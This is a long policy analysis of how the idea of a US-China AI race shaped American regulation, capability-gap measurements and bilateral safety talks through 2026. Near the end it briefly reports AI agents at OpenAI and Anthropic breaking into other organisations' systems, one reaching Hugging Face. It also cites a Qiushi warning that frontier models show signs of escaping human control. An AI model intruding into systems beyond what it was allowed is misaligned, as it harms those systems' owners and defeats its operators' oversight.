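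Other critics accept that there is a race but dispute how to win it. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that the country that uses AI most widely will win, and that people in democracies will resist AI they don't trust. They therefore see independent testing and worker protections as ways to compete with China. If they are right, politicians could keep the race frame and still support stricter rules.

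### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill and warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". According to Responsible Statecraft, industry advocates also relied heavily on more conventional economic arguments about innovation.

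The California legislature passed SB 1047 anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models instead of assessing the risks of each system. Industry pressure may well have influenced him, but his stated reasoning did not depend on China. The campaign against the bill is good evidence that opponents of regulation found the race frame useful, but it does little to show that the frame led to the veto.

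### DeepSeek and the two ways to win

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order the same day. He had promised during the campaign to repeal it on his first day in office, so R1 can't have caused the decision, but it gave his administration a better justification. Sacks later said that R1 had proved Trump right, because the order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

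Supporters of export controls drew a different lesson from DeepSeek. In a 2025 debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the complaint by DeepSeek's chief executive that his problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips", not money. She took this as evidence that the controls were working.

The Trump administration soon changed the policy on chips. Biden's officials had treated chips as a chokepoint, and in their last days in office issued a "diffusion rule" that would have extended sales limits to many countries besides China. Trump's officials announced they would withdraw the rule while planning new controls aimed at China. Trump also approved the sale of advanced chips to a state-backed AI company in Saudi Arabia, and by January 2026 he had eased some of the restrictions on China itself. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, had argued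 that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

Both administrations wanted to win a race with China, but Biden's officials took winning to mean reaching AGI first, while Sacks took it to mean market share. This difference, and the choice of which companies to listen to, influenced chip policy more than the race frame did. NTD's *AI Race With China Raise Concerns for Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that officials and technology executives at a Washington forum in March 2026 agreed that China was a major challenge in the AI race but were still divided over exports. The frame may nonetheless have narrowed the debate, since both sides took American dominance as the goal and argued about the means.

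### "Winning the Race"

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its national AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). In a statement at the front, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan's text opens by saying that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance", as Asia Times quotes it, and adds that America and its allies must win "just like we won the space race". Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" in a White House (2025) press release.

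The plan called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, more exports of American AI and stricter enforcement of chip controls. The White House summary also lists research on understanding and controlling AI systems, better ways to evaluate them, and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. The plan included safety research even though it framed AI development as a race, but it treated binding rules mainly as an obstacle.

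The wording may have done harm abroad. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is one person's remark, reported second-hand, but it describes the kind of effect that a security dilemma would produce.

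### Attempts to block state laws

Congress has not passed a general law on AI, so the states have written most of the rules. Many companies and Republican politicians want a federal law that overrides state laws, known as pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. According to Abiri, the ban's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1 in July.

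Opposition to the ban was weaker than the vote margin suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, who had wanted to "outrace" China, voted with the majority after a compromise collapsed. But the ban's supporters needed only a simple majority in a Senate their party controlled, and even with the China argument they did not get one.

Supporters of pre-empting state AI laws tried again in November, when House leaders considered adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*), but Congress left pre-emption out of the bill.

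Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December, published by the White House as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and concluded that, to win, "United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The Nashua Telegraph's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025) reported that he said at the signing there was "only going to be one winner". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the contest was "pass/fail versus China", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*.

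The order told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to deny some federal broadband money to the states that had them. It also asked officials to draft a law for Congress that would leave alone state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

Trump also gave reasons that would apply even without a foreign rival. He argued that fifty sets of rules are hard for start-ups to follow, that some state laws interfere with commerce between states, and that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. He relied on the China argument most, and it was weakest, when he told reporters that Chinese companies go to one government for approval while American ones might need fifty approvals. That comparison supports having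 a single set of rules, but those rules could be strict or lenient. It also misdescribes laws like California's, which requires AI developers to publish and report information but not to get approval for a new model.

These were the main federal attempts at pre-emption up to late November 2026:

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI rules | Passed the House, failed 99–1 in the Senate |
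| November–December 2025 | Pre-emption in the defence bill | Left out |
| December 2025 | Executive order | In force, but can't repeal state laws |
| March 2026 | White House proposal for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | No statute |
| June 2026 | Draft bill with three years of pre-emption | Sponsors followed it with the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission's draft statement that federal law overrides some state AI rules | Put out for comment |
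| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Not yet law; under revision |

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the main attempts to override state AI laws over the previous year were executive actions, not statutes. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission can cancel state laws. No court had settled the question by the end of November.

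### The states that regulated anyway

Three large states adopted safety laws for frontier AI after the White House published "Winning the Race". Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, shortly after Trump's order. From January 2027 it will require large developers to publish similar frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. By June 2026, states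 were increasingly doing what the president had warned them not to do, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*.

The China argument did not stop these laws, but industry opposition may have made them milder. SB 1047 would have required safety tests before a model's release, while SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 even though Amodei supports the entente strategy, so at least one prominent believer in the race accepted state regulation of his own company.

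Colorado is the best example of a state retreating. Trump had criticised its 2024 AI Act in his order, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notifying people when companies use AI. EPIC complained that the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure probably contributed, but Polis already had reservations when he signed the original law, and Trump's complaint about false answers had nothing to do with China.

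### The order of May 2026 and the federal bill

The clearest case of the race argument affecting a decision came in May 2026, when Trump postponed signing an order that would have created a voluntary system for companies to share new models with the government before release. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traces the order to fears about the hacking abilities of systems such as Anthropic's Mythos. Lawfare reported that the White House called off the 21 May signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026), Trump explained, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and added that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

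Trump explained his decision when he made it, and the order placed no mandatory requirements on companies. Both facts make it more likely that fear of losing the lead influenced him. But *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks and Zuckerberg had lobbied him against signing, and he may have chosen the most acceptable way to explain giving in to them. Either way, the White House released a version of the order on 2 June, so the argument delayed the policy by only twelve days, though it may have changed its details.

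Two days later, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were circulating a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined safety duties for frontier developers with a three-year pre-emption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support the bill, so evidence of danger seems to have persuaded her when talk of a race had not.

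The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo annual audits, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The very largest would also have to hire a licensed outside body to assess their safety continuously. If a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, the commerce secretary could suspend its development or use for up to 90 days at a time. In return, states could not impose new duties on developers in the areas the bill covers. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of this restriction.

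Obernolte said the bill would "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill could halt a model, yet Obernolte supported it by citing the same goal that Trump had cited against a voluntary review.

None of the 11 AI bills that committees approved that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, Trahan's office published a revised summary calling for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws stricter than the federal one. That would remove most of what companies want from pre-emption, since the strictest state could still set the rules. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), which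 makes a federal standard with strong safety duties more likely, though Trump could veto it.

### Who promotes the race, and why

Companies have spent heavily to promote the idea of an AI race. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, the head of the military contractor Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Meta funded the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements about an AI race with China. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the 2025 plan and cited the rivalry in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for AI training. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman helped launch a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Capelouto (2026) reports in *China becomes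 a scapegoat for US data center backlash* that WIRED found a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to portray China as a technological threat.

Most of this evidence comes from Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The foundation also funded RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which helped shape Biden's chip policy, and it has close links with Anthropic. Transformer discloses this and criticises those organisations too, so its funding doesn't reliably predict its conclusions. Khlaaf and Myers West work for the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large AI companies, and accuse both safety groups and companies of exploiting the idea of an arms race. Abiri teaches law at Peking University and is affiliated with Yale.

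Companies did not create the race frame on their own. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) attributes the related idea of an AI cold war largely to officials and policy commentators who see AI as a national security issue. Defenders of the industry also accuse China of interfering in the debate. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) recounts OpenAI's June 2026 report that China-linked accounts had used its models in apparent covert campaigns about American AI policy. OpenAI benefits if people associate opposition to data centres with Beijing, but its report could still be accurate. The report is evidence of an attempt to influence Americans, but it does not show that the attempt succeeded.

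People with a financial interest in the argument can still believe it. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund after publishing his essay, and it now manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. He may be investing according to his beliefs. A better test of sincerity is whether people keep to the argument when it goes against their interests. Nvidia's idea of how to win the race would increase its own sales. Anthropic supports controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, which does it little harm, but it also endorsed a law that regulates its own work. Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competition two years after he jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government.

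The most direct evidence that the race frame changes officials' minds comes from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz. He has said that some officials favoured regulation until he mentioned China, then told him "we need to beat the Chinese". Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". Hashim also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, so the two publications are not independent sources. Andreessen took part in the conversations he describes, but officials may tell a wealthy investor what he wants to hear and then vote as they had always intended. Checking his account would require a record of what the officials supported before he spoke to them and how they acted afterwards.

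## How well the claim of a race with China fits the evidence

If the United States and China really are racing to develop AI, a lobbyist who tells an official so is stating a fact, and the official has good reason to act on it. The claim of a race implies four things that can be true or false separately: both countries have the same goal, neither is far ahead, whichever reaches the goal first will keep a lasting advantage, and each is moving faster because of the other.

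### What China says it wants

In Washington, the race is often described as one to AGI or superintelligence. China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, above all to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that countries benefited from without being first.

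Official wording is weak evidence of intentions, partly because governments mean different things by the same words. In September 2026 President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", and Beijing said it "attaches importance" to the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

Spending is harder to disguise. A state-led attempt to build AGI would probably need to pool the country's advanced chips, and Transformer found no concerted move to do so. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, had raised about $2 billion in total, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The funding gap may narrow, since Zhipu's market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Rendall and colleagues write that neither the US nor China has imposed the secrecy of the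 nuclear arms race, and that China does not obviously behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

*China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) reports that an expert from a leading Chinese university gave a similar account at a meeting in Tokyo. The expert said there was some interest in AGI, but it did not drive Party policy or most private investment. The expert may have wanted to reassure a foreign audience, but the plans and spending also support this account.

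Chinese company heads sound more like their American counterparts. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, "a very plain idea". Chinese companies seem to the writer to have begun to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence.

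ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a common view among Chinese scientists that software alone won't produce human-level intelligence, which also requires experience of the physical world, for example through robots. This view grew partly out of a shortage of computing power and is gaining influence among senior policymakers. If Beijing one day decides to race towards AGI, it may therefore aim for a different kind from the one American companies are trying to build.

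Both governments treat AI as strategic. In *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, the Chinese commentator Zhou Li (2026) writes that the major powers all see AI as a way to seize the "commanding heights" of future development and are competing fiercely over it. Beijing also invests heavily in chips. The third phase of its state chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. But a country would want its own chips for phones, factories and weapons even if it had no interest in AGI.

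China's aims fit David Sacks's idea of a race for market share much better than Leopold Aschenbrenner's idea of a race to superintelligence. The United States and China both want large AI industries with foreign customers, so they are competing for market share. There is little evidence that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first.

### The warning in Qiushi

On 16 November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay that took the dangers of advanced AI more seriously than the national plans do. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the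 Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers understood "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

The warning is one sentence in a long essay. The same paragraph covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay also criticizes the gap between rich and poor countries, and "individual countries" that keep imposing export controls and breaking up the AI supply chain. It calls for red lines and for AI to remain under human control, but it also supports leaving industry reasonable room to experiment and does not propose slowing down.

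The passage was deliberate, since Qiushi repeated it eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), a shorter piece on the journal's website. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks before the essay appeared. The Party evidently considers loss of control a legitimate subject for its theorists.

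But the essay can't show how much growth Beijing would give up to reduce the risk. Some readers take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. It came out three days before Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen, so it may have been meant partly for foreign readers. Some Americans who believe in an intelligence explosion conclude that the world needs limits on AI, while others, like Aschenbrenner, conclude that their country must reach one first. If Chinese leaders come to share the belief, they may divide in the same way.

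### How far behind Chinese models are

American models lead on the main measures of overall AI capability, although three times as many Americans told Pew that China was ahead in AI as said the United States was. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the American research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of that scale was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months.

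The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US government, uses a method from educational testing. It treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, then calculates how long ago American models reached the ability of the newest Chinese one.

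When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On CAISI's published scale, DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With that gap, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results put its model only about two months behind. Developers choose which benchmarks to report, and the answers to public ones can end up in a model's training data. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some that are not public. On one of these, which tests whether a model can rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a public mathematics test, they scored 97 and 100.

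The lag was somewhat shorter for GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar to a GPT model released six months earlier, in December 2025. In hacking and other cyber tasks, it matched an Anthropic model from February. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, looked stronger still in some rankings, and Zhou reports that it came fourth among 189 models in one independent comparison. But the *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that it performed well below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks.

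Measurements in percent make the gap look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 percent, also a record low. But Abiri cited 2 percent in 2025, so these figures evidently come from different measures and don't form a single trend.

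A small gap in test scores can also represent many months of progress. When the best models answer nearly every question on a test, a weaker model can score almost as well and still be much worse at harder work. GLM-5.2 trailed Anthropic's Mythos Preview by less than 2 points on graduate-level science questions but by 38 points on the private software test.

Even when the gap is measured in months, its size depends on the definition. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model usually falls between two American ones in capability. For example, if a Chinese model released in June is better than the leading American model from October but worse than the one from January, it is eight months behind compared with the October model and five months behind compared with the January one.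 The alternative is to draw a smooth trend line for each country and measure the distance between the two.

These were the main estimates up to late November 2026:

| Source | Comparison | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best models on a combined index | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
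| ChinaTechNews, June 2026 figure | Performance of leading models | 6 percent |
| China Daily, October 2026 | Performance of top models | about 3 percent |

Forecasts for the near future also conflict. China Daily described a narrowing gap, but *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November that China's lag could reach nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on the output of a stronger one.

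CAISI's results deserve the most weight because its methods are public and include private tests. CAISI is part of a government that often says America leads, which is a reason for caution, but Epoch's separate index shows a similar lag. The evidence is also far better than it was during the missile gap, when analysts inferred hundreds of missiles that did not exist. China's leading developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so foreign testers can download and run the models. Testers can't do this with models that companies keep private, so the real gap between laboratories may be larger or smaller than the gap between their public models.

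The United States is ahead of China, though the two are close if a gap of six to nine months counts as close. In late 2024, the writer Gwern (2024) proposed testing the claim that America must "accelerate or die" by asking whether, eighteen months later, people would be using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was undeniably better. According to CAISI's figures from May 2026, people had no reason to do so.

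### Whether an early lead would last

Being first has so far given American companies a lead of months. That counts against the idea that any lead in AI is decisive, but it doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's claim, which was about superintelligence.

A lag that stays the same in months can matter more if AI progress speeds up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Seven months of progress equals about 3.5 points at the slower rate and 8 at the faster one. Seven months might bring far more progress if AI systems took over most AI research, but nobody has yet observed this.

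The behaviour of Chinese developers suggests that they do not see AI development as a winner-take-all race. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all let competitors download their best models, which would make little sense near the end of such a race. But companies that are behind have other reasons to release their models, because doing so gains them users and takes business from American companies that charge for access. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) also suggests that openness makes China less dependent on foreign-controlled technology.

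### Whether each country speeds up because of the other

Chinese AI policy responds partly to how leaders see China's technology relative to that of other countries. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe a cycle since 2017 in which Beijing has moved between controlling AI and promoting its growth as that view and the state of the economy changed. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported that Chinese advances were adding to the pressure on American companies and policymakers.

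It is harder to show that either country would otherwise have gone more slowly. Kulacki sees much the same loop of American restrictions and Chinese self-reliance as Paraná does, but he concedes that nobody can know how Chinese technology would have developed without the restrictions. The Biden administration's chip controls may have made Beijing spend more on chips, but China had set up the first phase of its chip fund in 2014, eight years before them. Chinese support for open-source AI also predates the tighter controls.

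Domestic competition may explain much of the speed of AI development. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and dozens of strong Chinese developers. Kulacki's Chinese expert described hundreds of small and medium-sized firms competing with one another. OpenAI would have to outdo Anthropic and Google even if China had no AI industry. The argument that each country is making the other move faster is therefore strongest for chips and export controls, where governments make the decisions, and weaker for new models.

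### DeepSeek and the self-fulfilling argument

Critics often say that talk of a race will create one. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes how this could happen, based on reactions to DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025. It compares what the American government and Chinese state media said about the model with discussions on Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. According to the paper, officials use claims about a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions. They then cite these measures as proof of the race, and the process starts again.

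Different groups drew different conclusions from DeepSeek's use of the Nvidia H800 to train its model. Nvidia had reduced the chip's performance to sell it in China under the US export controls. A committee of the US House of Representatives treated DeepSeek's success as a sign that the controls had gaps and a reason to tighten them. China's state news agency Xinhua said that the controls had failed and that sanctions only forced Chinese firms to innovate. Users of the Chinese site Zhihu were less triumphant and noted that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software. Reddit users mainly discussed what the chip meant for Nvidia's share price.

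Before R1, American investors and officials assumed that better AI required ever more computing power. This assumption led to spending on data centres, which then seemed to confirm it. R1 performed well with much less computing power than people assumed its rivals needed, but American officials concluded that the country should build data centres faster.

Not every Chinese commentator put DeepSeek in the same race as American AI. A commentary in the journal Beijing Cultural Review, introduced in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, presented the company as an alternative on a separate and more "human-centered" path.

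The study is good evidence that officials in both countries can fit the same fact into opposite stories. It is weaker evidence that these stories caused the policies, because officials might have wanted tighter controls or more data centres anyway. Liu and Widder also overstate their case when they write that commentary about the race does not describe a fact. The gap between two models' test scores does not depend on what politicians call it, though claims about a rival's aims may be doubtful.

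Their argument also combines two processes that have different remedies. The first is that acting on a claim can make it true. If American controls lead China to build a chip industry that it would not have built otherwise, the United States ends up with a stronger rival, and it would be a mistake to deny that the rival exists. The second is that people can mistake the effects of their own belief for evidence supporting it. American data centres show what Americans believe about AI, so citing them as evidence of Chinese intentions is circular. Better evidence about China would correct this error.

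Ordinary rivalry can look much like this loop, since rivals also spend money, watch each other and respond. The order of events helps to distinguish the two. If a Chinese programme began before the American measure it supposedly answers, as the chip fund did, that suggests independent ambition. Washington had eased some of its chip restrictions by January 2026, which offers another test. If Beijing's push for its own chips is mainly a reaction, it should weaken as long as the restrictions stay loose, though Chinese leaders may reasonably fear that a later president will restore them.

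Ordinary rivals should also respond to news about who is ahead. There is a sensible explanation for the American reaction to DeepSeek's R1, which appears to fail this test. A country with more chips can gain more from new methods that get more out of each chip.

American arguments against AI rules are harder to explain in this way. Sacks defended the repeal of Biden's safety order by pointing to R1 as a sign that China was catching up. Trump defended postponing his own order in May 2026 by pointing to America's lead, which CAISI estimated that month at about eight months. A competitor with a narrow lead may have good reason to hurry whether or not its rival is gaining. But if officials cite both a small gap and a comfortable one as reasons against safety rules, the size of the gap does not decide the policy. Officials could show otherwise by stating in advance how large a lead would leave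 time for safety testing.

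## American and Chinese talks on AI safety, 2024–2026

Calling AI development a race does not rule out all cooperation. The Trump administration, which had titled its AI strategy "Winning the Race", discussed AI safety with China at three summits in 2026. The two governments agreed to hold talks and to warn each other about incidents. According to American officials, they also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Nothing they announced requires either country to develop AI more slowly.

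### Geneva and the two-year gap

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* recounts that the Americans focused on misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticised American restrictions on their industry. Some Americans complained privately that Beijing had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, and that the talks never seriously addressed the risks of frontier models. A few months later the United States organised a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

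In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* treats this as a result of the Geneva talks. The agreement was narrow and did not require either country to slow its AI research. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whose views the article summarises, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications systems is unrealistic. He would rather add detailed rules to the 2024 agreement and bring in other nuclear powers.

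The two governments then held no official talks on AI risks for about two years. According to Geopolitechs, the new Trump administration showed little interest in reviving them, and its negotiations with China over AI were mostly about chips. The disappointing first meeting, the change of government and the dispute over chips are at least as plausible causes of the gap as the race frame. The race frame does not explain the gap well, because Biden's officials also thought they were in a race and still went to Geneva.

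### Why the talks resumed

Geopolitechs suggests that alarm at the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model led Washington to return to talks with China. On 24 April 2026 a Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing. The timing fits this explanation, but it is also the main evidence for it.

Rivalry may itself have given Washington two reasons to talk, both of which someone who cares only about winning could accept. If the United States reviewed models like Mythos before their release, American companies would lose time while Chinese ones caught up, so American officials would want China to introduce similar checks. And if the United States restricted access to its most dangerous models but China did not, criminals and terrorists could get equivalent ones from Chinese developers.

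The summit took place from 13 to 15 May. Four days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the AI talks one of the summit's three "most important achievements", so the omission doesn't mean that the administration thought them unimportant. The fact sheet's subtitle addresses workers, farmers and industry, who may have cared more about aircraft and farm sales.

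Bessent said that the two countries could discuss AI because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he did not think there would be such discussions if China were ahead, and he expected to set American practices and values and then "roll those out to the world". Chinese commentators, by contrast, thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reports.

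Bessent's reasoning treats an American lead as a condition for cooperation, so a claim that China was ahead could end the talks even if it were false. By his logic, an American government that believed the claim would have less reason to continue, just when it might most want to know what China was building. Eisenhower did not apply such a condition in 1958, when he began talks on a nuclear test ban while official forecasts of Soviet missiles were near their peak.

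The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, suggests that China had its own reasons to talk. The Communist Party may fear that an American company, under pressure to release a model quickly, will release a dangerous one, and that the resulting chaos across China could threaten the Party's rule. This is a guess about private motives, but in July Xi Jinping said publicly that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control".

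### The call to slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were using internally had broken into other organisations' systems. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that both companies paused training on their new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. In one incident, an OpenAI agent got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) reports that an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu helped contain the breach.

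That month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement warning that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build better AI, but did not specify how. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. According to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic wanted the industry to agree soon on a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's chief scientist supported slowing down together if safety work needed the time. Neither company committed to a lasting pause.

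Some people who wanted to slow AI development also described it as a race. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, warned against haste by accusing AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted the contest with China but tried to make room for safety within it. He argued that stricter regulation would require cooperation with China, but he wanted democratic countries to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead.

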